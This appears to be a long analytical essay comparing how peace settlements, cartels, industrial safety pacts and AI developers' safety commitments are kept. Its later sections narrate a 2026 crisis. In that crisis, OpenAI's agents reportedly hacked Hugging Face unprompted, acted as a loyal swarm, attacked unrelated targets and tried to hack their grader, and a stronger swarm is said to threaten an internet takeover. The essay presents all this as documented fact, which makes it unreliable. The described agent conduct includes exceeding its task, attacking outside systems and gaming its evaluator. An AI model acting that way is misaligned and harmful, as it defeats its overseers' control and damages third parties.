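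The case supports only part of Walter's theory. Britain enforced the agreement but was also a party to the conflict, and it did not have to disarm. Fortna's data count the peace from the 1994 ceasefires and list no UN peacekeepers. The long delay in disarming the IRA does fit Walter's finding that former enemies feel safer if each can keep some visible arms during the transition.

### Which features have statistical support?

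| Feature | Statistical evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Peacekeepers accepted by both sides | Fortna's 115 periods of peace | Rivals who accept them may already want peace |
| Outside guarantees | Walter's 41 civil wars, Fortna's 48 ceasefires between states | Few guarantees, and some debatable classifications |
| Demilitarised zones and joint commissions | Fortna's 48 ceasefires | Agreements usually combine several measures |
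| Several kinds of power-sharing | Hartzell and Hoddie's 38 settlements | Pospieszna and Schneider found that power-sharing did not prevent new conflict |
| Full military power-sharing in practice | Hoddie and Hartzell's 16 agreements | A failed settlement cannot complete its terms |

The evidence is strongest for consent-based peacekeeping, because Fortna showed that peacekeepers tended to go to difficult cases. The evidence for power-sharing is weaker, because studies disagree about whether it works.

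The case for phased disarmament, independent witnesses, limited penalties and monitors who can say who broke an agreement rests mainly on histories such as Northern Ireland's. The Minsk agreements, which failed to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2021, had international monitors, but Charap and colleagues note that the monitors had no mandate to assign responsibility for violations. The agreements were also vague and included no penalties or procedure for renegotiation. In Northern Ireland, a separate monitoring commission named the groups behind paramilitary violence from 2004 and could recommend penalties for the parties linked to them. That difference alone can't explain the two outcomes, because the Minsk agreements also left Russia's main reasons for intervening unresolved.

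## How have competing firms kept agreements with one another?

Economists have studied cartels, in which competing firms agree to raise prices or divide up a market, more thoroughly than any other pact between firms. Firms in an illegal cartel can't ask a court to enforce their agreement, and a written record of it may help to convict them, but many still keep such agreements for years.

### How long cartels last and why they end

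In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Levenstein and Suslow reviewed studies of cartels from the nineteenth century onwards. Average lifetimes in the larger samples ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, but many cartels collapsed within a year and a few lasted for decades. Their later paper, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. Those lasted 8.1 years on average, and just under a tenth ended within two years. These averages probably overstate how long cartels last, because prosecutors and historians rarely notice one that falls apart in a few months.

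Antitrust authorities ended 49 of the 81 cartels without help from a member. Another 17 ended after a member confessed in return for amnesty, which is a form of defection. Newcomers to the market ended seven, cheating ended six, and the cause was unknown for the other two.

Confessions to regulators show that firms weigh the value of a pact before they betray it. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, told the European Commission about its cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, but not about its cartel in methylglucamine. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large producer, refused to join, whereas the two firms in the methylglucamine cartel controlled the entire world market.

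Cheating looks equally unimportant in the older case studies. Of 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries, just over a third ended because new firms entered the market, about a quarter because bargaining failed, and only three because of cheating. In other samples, between 24 and 59 per cent of break-ups are attributed to "cheating and disagreement", a category that combines two different problems. A firm that wants a bigger market share may first argue for it and then start undercutting the others, so assigning a single cause is partly a matter of judgement.

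Bargaining fails because an agreement that once suited everyone stops suiting someone, as when costs change, demand falls or one member outgrows its quota. In February 2005 the members of a European wax cartel met in Hamburg and could not agree on prices. Shell, a member, applied for leniency the following month.

New competitors are harder to deal with through negotiation, because firms outside a cartel also profit from its high prices. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993. By the first half of 1994, members of the vitamin B6 cartel had decided that it was no longer viable.

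### Secret price cuts

Suppose four firms agree to sell a chemical for $1,000 a tonne. Each firm spends $600 to make a tonne and sells 100 tonnes a month, for a monthly profit of $40,000. One firm then quietly offers $950 to a customer that has been buying 20 tonnes a month from each of the other three. The cheating firm sells 60 more tonnes a month and makes an extra $21,000, while the monthly profit of each other firm drops to $32,000.

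An open price cut would have gained the cheat very little, because the others could have matched it the same day. But they can't see this cut. They know only that their sales have fallen by a fifth, which would also happen if demand were weak. If they hold their prices and somebody is cheating, they will lose more customers. Any firm that suspects cheating therefore starts offering its own discounts, which take sales from the rest and make them suspicious too. If the price ends up at $700, each firm earns about $10,000, and even the cheat earns less than before it cheated.

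A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, broke up in 1990 after 11 months, when one producer charged far less than the agreed price.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that the temptation to cheat makes cartels inherently unstable. Twenty years later, Edward Green and Robert Porter replied that occasional price wars may keep firms to their agreements, as in a repeated game where players cooperate because they fear punishment. Levenstein and Suslow's evidence fits neither view very well. Successful cartels mostly avoided price wars by making cheating easy to detect.

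### Monitoring and compensation

About four-fifths of the 81 cartels exchanged sales or price information to monitor one another. Makers of insulated pipes had their auditors certify annual sales and then swapped the certificates. Most members of a European cardboard cartel reported their orders, production and sales to Fides, a Zurich company that sent back the combined totals.

In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, senior executives nicknamed "the masters" set the broad terms, and lower-level managers nicknamed "the sherpas" shared monthly sales figures. A firm that sold more than its quota in a year had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less. This removed most of the gain from overselling, and nobody had to decide whether the firm had cheated or been lucky.

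Levenstein and Suslow estimated how a cartel's ways of enforcing its agreement affected its risk of breaking up from within, including through a confession. The risk was about 86 per cent lower in cartels with a compensation scheme and 78 per cent lower in those that a trade association helped to run. It was about four times as high in cartels that had retaliated against a cheating member. These estimates are rough because the data include only 32 such break-ups. They also do not prove that retaliation destroys cartels, because a cartel that is already failing has more cheating to punish. But they do suggest that harsh punishment rarely saves a failing cartel.

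In the American sugar refiners' cartel of the late 1920s and early 1930s, a firm accused of breaking the rules could try to prove its innocence before the cartel's trade body, the Sugar Institute, which worked like a court. When a firm did break the rules, the others usually ignored the violation or matched the firm's terms instead of starting a general price war.

Cartels were also less stable when members were impatient, as the theory of repeated games predicts. The risk of an internal break-up more than tripled when a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. A heavily indebted AI developer could likewise put a safety pact at risk. Ordinary changes in interest rates made no difference among the 81 cartels, though *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015), the same economists' study of over 500 American cartels, found more break-ups when real rates were high. The number of members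 had no measurable effect on how long a cartel lasted.

### Nuclear plants as hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. Much the same fault had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, temporarily shut other reactors of the same design and imposed new requirements on the whole industry.

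That December the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other companies, who know from their own plants what a badly run control room looks like. They spend about two weeks watching people work and then rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

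*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO kept those ratings from the public but showed them to the assembled chief executives once a year, company by company. An executive with a poor rating had to sit among peers who now knew that his plant endangered theirs.

Rees took his title from the idea that each plant is a hostage to the others, since a serious accident at any one could turn the public and the regulator against them all. By law, if damages from an accident exceed the owner's insurance, the owners of every other reactor also have to contribute.

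Sharing a reputation with its rivals does not by itself make a company careful. Suppose 50 companies would each lose $400 million from an accident at any one of them, and one company can reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point for $10 million. The precaution is worth $200 million to the industry but only $4 million to that company, so it will not take it. The other 49 have a strong reason to make it do so. Shared reputation therefore explains why rivals would pay to inspect one another, but they still need a way to act on what they find.

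Two other bodies gave the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) leverage over nuclear plant operators. The first was the industry's mutual insurer, founded in 1980, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Expulsion from INPO would therefore threaten a plant's insurance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident. The second was the NRC, which could close a plant.

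INPO needed the help of the regulator, the NRC, at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. It had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. When the company's recovery plans looked inadequate, INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to its directors. This peer pressure soon forced out the company's chairman and president, but by then the shutdown had already stopped the plant from earning money.

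American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO deserves some of the credit, along with tighter regulation and, later, competitive electricity markets that rewarded reliable plants. INPO also missed problems, including a deep hole that acid had eaten in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor. Workers found the hole in 2002, and the NRC had missed it too.

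Unlike AI developers, most electricity companies were regional monopolies in the early years of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so a company lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor.

### Responsible Care without sanctions

The chemical industry had the same reputational problem and chose a weaker remedy. In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept a set of principles and six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. They assessed their own progress, and no outside inspectors checked them.

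Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in 2000 by comparing members with other chemical companies. They used official records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by how harmful it was. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. Once the programme was running, members also improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

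Dirty companies might have improved slowly with or without Responsible Care. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for this in 2013, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study they found that membership cut accidents by about 69 per cent. The results probably differ partly because an explosion makes the news and is expensive for the plant's owner, whereas few people notice if routine emissions fall slowly.

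Responsible Care may have protected the chemical industry's reputation without reducing its pollution. King and Michael Barnett reported in 2008 that, after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the share prices of the others. If a pact can reassure investors without reducing pollution, its members have less reason to pay for a stricter one.

From 2005 the association no longer let members simply declare that they were following the codes. It required outside auditors to certify their management systems, and it began to publish performance figures for individual companies. But the auditors certify how a company manages its risks, not how much it emits. The studies by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger stop before certification began, so they can't show whether it worked.

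### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks competing clothing brands and retailers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. The number of signatory companies rose from 40 to 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

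The brands agreed to pay for independent engineers to inspect their suppliers' factories, and the Accord published each factory's results. Brands also had to help make repairs affordable. If a factory refused to make the repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from it, so its owner could not replace a strict customer with a laxer signatory.

Unlike members of INPO or Responsible Care, the brands made their promises to unions rather than to their rivals. A competitor may hesitate to report a breach if it is behind on its own repairs, but unions have a reason to report one because they represent the people who work in the buildings. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and ask a national court to enforce the award. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Both brands settled, and one agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3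 million, most of it for factory repairs.

By October 2018, engineers had found more than 122,000 safety violations and confirmed repairs to about 90 per cent of them, according to *Remembering Rana Plaza*, a FashionUnited article by a Bangladeshi manufacturer. The author credits enforceable rules, public scrutiny and pressure from buyers.

The RMG Sustainability Council, which brands, unions and factory owners run together, took over the inspections in 2020. At the end of June 2026 the programme covered 1,773 factories, and the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) lists 156,325 hazards found since the programme began. Inspectors had confirmed repairs to 81 per cent. Factories said they had dealt with 88 per cent, so inspectors had yet to check about 11,000 claimed repairs. Inspections since 2018 have added more than 60,000 hazards, and the method of calculation changed in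 January 2026, so the 81 per cent does not mean that safety has declined since 2018.

The repairs are also far from complete. In April 2026 the International Accord acknowledged, on its *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* page, that hundreds of factories still had unrepaired hazards. In October 2025 a fire in the Mirpur district of Dhaka killed at least 16 people behind locked exits. The programme did not cover the premises because they supplied no known signatory.

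Each time the Accord has expired, its members have had to decide whether to stay bound. Over 190 companies renewed it in 2018. Inside Retail Asia's *A new accord to protect garment workers is in effect* (2021) reported that in 2021 brands and factory owners wanted a replacement that would not be legally binding. The unions refused, and after a three-month extension the brands accepted another binding agreement. By then the Rana Plaza collapse was eight years past, and the brands would probably have dropped enforcement if the unions had not insisted on it.

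The current international agreement dates from November 2023 and renews automatically after three years for another three. It had a record 300 signatories in September 2026, according to the International Accord (2026). But the separate agreement for Bangladesh runs only until 31 December 2026. Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* reported that brands and unions were still preparing to negotiate its renewal.

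A brand that leaves an agreement faces some bad publicity and little else. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026) reported that Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP were among four companies that declined to renew a sister agreement for Pakistan. That April, campaigners protested outside a Hugo Boss shop in London. LPP had more than 100 suppliers in Pakistan and Hugo Boss had eight main factories there, according to figures in FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord*. Public anger tends to fall on the best-known brand, even if another brand's exit endangers more workers. Other companies never joined. Decathlon told Just Style that it runs its own building checks with an outside auditor, and a company can cite such a scheme when campaigners ask why it hasn't signed.

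### What held the safety pacts together

| | INPO | Responsible Care | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared reputation** | Very strong, since one accident could close many plants | Strong after Bhopal | Strong for famous brands, weak for obscure ones |
| **Outside inspection** | Engineers from INPO and other companies, with confidential ratings | None at first, outside auditors from 2005 | Independent engineers, with published results |
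| **Cost of expulsion or exit** | Loss of insurance that a plant needs to operate | Loss of membership and a logo | Bad publicity for brands, lost customers for factories |
| **Threat behind the pact** | A regulator that can close plants | Ordinary environmental law, not tied to the codes | Arbitration and foreign courts |

Inspection and sanctions explain the three industries' different results better than reputation does, since all three had a reputation to protect. Responsible Care began with neither inspection nor sanctions, and its members' pollution fell more slowly than their competitors' did. INPO relied on a regulator and an insurer, while the Accord managed without a strong local regulator because its members had given unions the right to take them to arbitration. Three cases can't establish a rule, and these differ in many other ways. AI development also differs from them, since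 a brand in the Accord can pass much of the cost of a fire door to its supplier, but an AI developer that delays a model bears the cost itself.

Cartels and safety pacts use many of the same methods. Fides collected confidential figures from competing cardboard makers, and INPO collects confidential reports from competing power companies. Cartel members have worked together to drive out rivals, and clothing brands work together to stop buying from a dangerous factory. But a cartel restricts output to raise its members' profits at their customers' expense, while a safety pact claims to protect people outside it.

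That claim is easier to check for fire exits than for a pact to slow down AI, which would restrict output directly. Developers might earn more from a slowdown even if it made nobody safer, so competition authorities would have reason to examine their motives closely. The Accord publishes what its inspectors find, which gives outsiders some evidence that the benefit is real. INPO's secrecy also has a purpose, since plant staff may speak more freely to inspectors who will not publish their mistakes, but it leaves the public to judge INPO mainly by how well the reactors run.

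## Did AI developers keep the promises they made before the crisis of 2026?

AI developers made several safety promises between 2018 and 2025, mostly without the inspectors and penalties that supported INPO and the Bangladesh Accord. They generally kept the promises that required little sacrifice, but weakened or dropped several that could have made them lose their place at the frontier.

### OpenAI's Charter and its call for a speed limit

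In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

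The promise would apply near the end of a race, when, according to the theory of repeated games, promises are hardest to keep. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success, and it has little commercial reason to conclude that a competitor is both. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing in December 2026, and outsiders can't tell whether that was because no rival had met the conditions or because OpenAI had chosen not to apply them.

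In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out its Charter's promise to step aside for a safer project, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer do so. But the Charter stayed on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, so it is unclear whether the promise still stands.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate per year. It also called for an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, to audit any project above a set level of capability or computing power, and said companies could start voluntarily following some of the rules the agency was likely to set. This was a proposal, so OpenAI broke no promise by carrying on as before. The document gave no rate, deadline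 or way to measure growth. Altman and Brockman proposed limits again in November 2026, still without giving a number.

### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people identify AI-generated audio and images, and have testers probe their models for dangers. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model. The other commitments covered public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI to address major social problems.

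The White House created no system for checking whether the companies did any of this. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

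The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but 17 fits the company scores it describes.)

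A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Other scores are generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, many of them only because they made no audio or image models. The scores also can't show whether a company did something because it had promised to or would have done it anyway.

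Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies had the six highest scores in the White House study, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other ten. Membership may have helped, but large frontier developers probably also had more staff to do the work and write it up.

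The Forum's members support a fund for independent safety research, and in 2025 the Forum announced an agreement to share information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public. INPO is secretive too, but it has inspectors and the backing of an insurer. Felstead argues that developers could make deeper and more binding commitments by dealing with one another directly. OpenAI and Anthropic took a step in that direction in 2025 by running a joint pilot exercise in evaluating alignment.

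### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks, including when they would halt work they could not make safe. Anyone could see whether a company had published its framework, but outsiders had no general right to check whether the company followed it.

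Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that 12 companies had published frameworks and six had not, despite signing a pledge to do so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed the pledge.

The researchers graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. A company that combined the best provisions from the 12 frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so every company could have scored at least 20 percentage points higher by using provisions that already existed.

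Eight companies appear in both studies.

| | White House commitments, evidence of compliance | Seoul frameworks, strength of written policy |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 33% |
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% |
| **Google** | 77% | 20% |
| **Microsoft** | 73% | 18% |
| **Amazon** | 67% | 18% |
| **Meta** | 67% | 21% |
| **Nvidia** | 50% | 16% |
| **Cohere** | 43% | 8% |

Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies had written, not what they did, and used a standard that older industries took decades to reach. The lower scores in the second column therefore do not mean that companies became less reliable. The study gave credit for having a process without judging its quality. Its authors' employer, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. Rankings also vary with the method. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind in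 this study, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

Written policies can also be a poor guide to what developers do. As Stelling and colleagues note, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although it had committed to share evaluation results. A draft of xAI's framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published in August.

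### How company policies treat rivals

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy implicitly required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

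Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it when that was hard.

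In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with safety goals that it grades itself against. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a sufficiently capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. About once a year, an outside reviewer also checks whether the company has followed its main procedures.

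OpenAI had already made some of its safeguards depend on what its rivals did. According to Fortune (2025), its earlier rule barred releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that rule in April 2025 and requires safeguards for models with "High" capability. At "Critical" capability, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

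| Situation | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | OpenAI's policy, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **The company has a clear lead** | Delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead | Usual safeguards |
| **All close rivals have strong safeguards** | Match or exceed them, with a delay if necessary | Usual safeguards |
| **A close rival has weak safeguards** | Keep its own planned safeguards, with no promise to delay | Lower safeguards allowed, on conditions |

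Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to what it calls highly capable models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead at that level may not last long. Anthropic can also redefine the threshold with its board's approval. In July 2026 it made clear that steady progress would not count as a dramatic acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

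If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model mainly because other companies' models create much of the danger anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company must also explain how it compares with its rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make the decision more visible, but they don't give competitors or governments any power to stop it.

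### "Only if rivals do the same"

In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst outcome for a developer is to hold back alone. It can avoid this by promising to hold back only if its rival does too, provided it can see what the rival is doing. Developers can therefore make much larger conditional promises than unconditional ones. In an assurance game, two such promises could be enough to start a pact if each side could check the other.

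But if every developer makes the same conditional promise, they can all keep racing without breaking their word. Tech Trenches made this objection to a slowdown pledge that Anthropic offered in June 2026, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it because at least one rival would always refuse.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a company has four close rivals, each with an 80 per cent chance of adopting strong safeguards. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four do so is 41 per cent. If the company also has only an 80 per cent chance of getting good evidence of each rival's safeguards, the chance that it has to act drops to 17 per cent. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply and will have to use its judgement.

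If every developer adopted OpenAI's clause, a single careless company could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way. OpenAI's requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should limit the damage, but OpenAI itself judges whether the requirement is met. The clause does have a sound reason, since strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may prevent little extra harm if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model.

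Conditional promises would be harder to evade if they named the rivals concerned, set a deadline and let an outsider decide whether the rivals had complied. Neither company's policy does this.

### Habits and costs

Developers' voluntary promises produced practices that spread between rivals. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its own reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta's framework as a partial source for its choice of risks to track. Governments then built on these documents. European rules and a California law now refer to safety frameworks, and California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit those legal requirements.

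A less flattering explanation is that these habits lasted because they were easy to keep, while promises to stop gave way as competition grew. Anthropic's change of policy is the clearest example. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had never said the original commitment depended on rivals doing the same. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he thought it more honest to say so than to break them quietly later. Saying so also has some practical value, because rivals and governments can stop relying on a promise the company no longer means to keep.

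OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence that developers did keep promises. On 7 August it paused internal work on a model called Astra, which it thought might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, until it could meet stricter security requirements. That work and the company's largest planned training run of its kind were still on hold on 18 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI also introduced new monitoring that added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release.

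This was a sacrifice, and it was consistent with the framework's rule on halting development. But OpenAI also had urgent security reasons to stop, because one of its models had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company was also rewriting the framework at the time, which it had said in 2025 it expected to do before any model became Critical. OpenAI could therefore decide both when to stop and what standard it had to meet before starting again.

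## What did the crisis of 2026 lead AI developers and governments to agree?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test without being told to. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports that hundreds of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were involved. Amodei describes them as a swarm that behaved like a fanatically loyal group. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

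Amodei was more worried about what a stronger but equally misaligned swarm might do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the attack had been its own failure. As with Three Mile Island, one company's accident became a problem for the whole industry. Anthropic, Google and Meta soon disclosed further incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), which also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them.

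### The calls to slow down

Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused them of gambling with people's lives. His statement drew more than 150 million views, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). Days later Altman, who in 2023 had rejected the open letter calling for a pause, told OpenAI's staff that the company might adjust its pace, possibly together with other developers. He conceded that some of them might refuse.

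Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he worried about recursive self-improvement, which he believed had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer. He argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of that time. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

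His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access, who would check whether it was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step, which, unlike the common limits, did not require its rivals' agreement, and asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies.

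Several of those rivals were encouraging. Musk endorsed the essay, and Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. He thought governments could help most with international coordination, but that companies should first do what they could themselves. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had also welcomed a "deliberate pace", according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026).

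Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reported that Trump had rebuked Amodei's pledge on social media and dismissed predictions of doom as "a hoax". But Trump also had a reason to act on safety, because congressional elections were due on 3 November and more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI.

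### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump held a lunch for nearly two dozen technology executives, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Nadella attended but did not sign, and neither did Jeff Bezos of Amazon or the heads of AMD and Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. "Super intelligence" in the accord's title is Trump's preferred name for AI, including systems well short of superintelligence.

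The Accord is one page long. It asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
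3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The text doesn't say whether any of this will become compulsory, only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

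Eastland noted that the Accord says companies "should" adopt the four layers, which sounds like a recommendation. But its closing lines, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commit each signatory to the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them. A company that never hired an auditor would therefore break this commitment, but there is no penalty for that. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply while their auditors applied very different standards.

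The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead. The difference matters because a board that learns of a serious problem can accept it without telling rival companies or the public.

Amodei's essay had asked for a good deal more.

| Amodei's essay, 12 September | The Accord, 29 September |
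|---|---|
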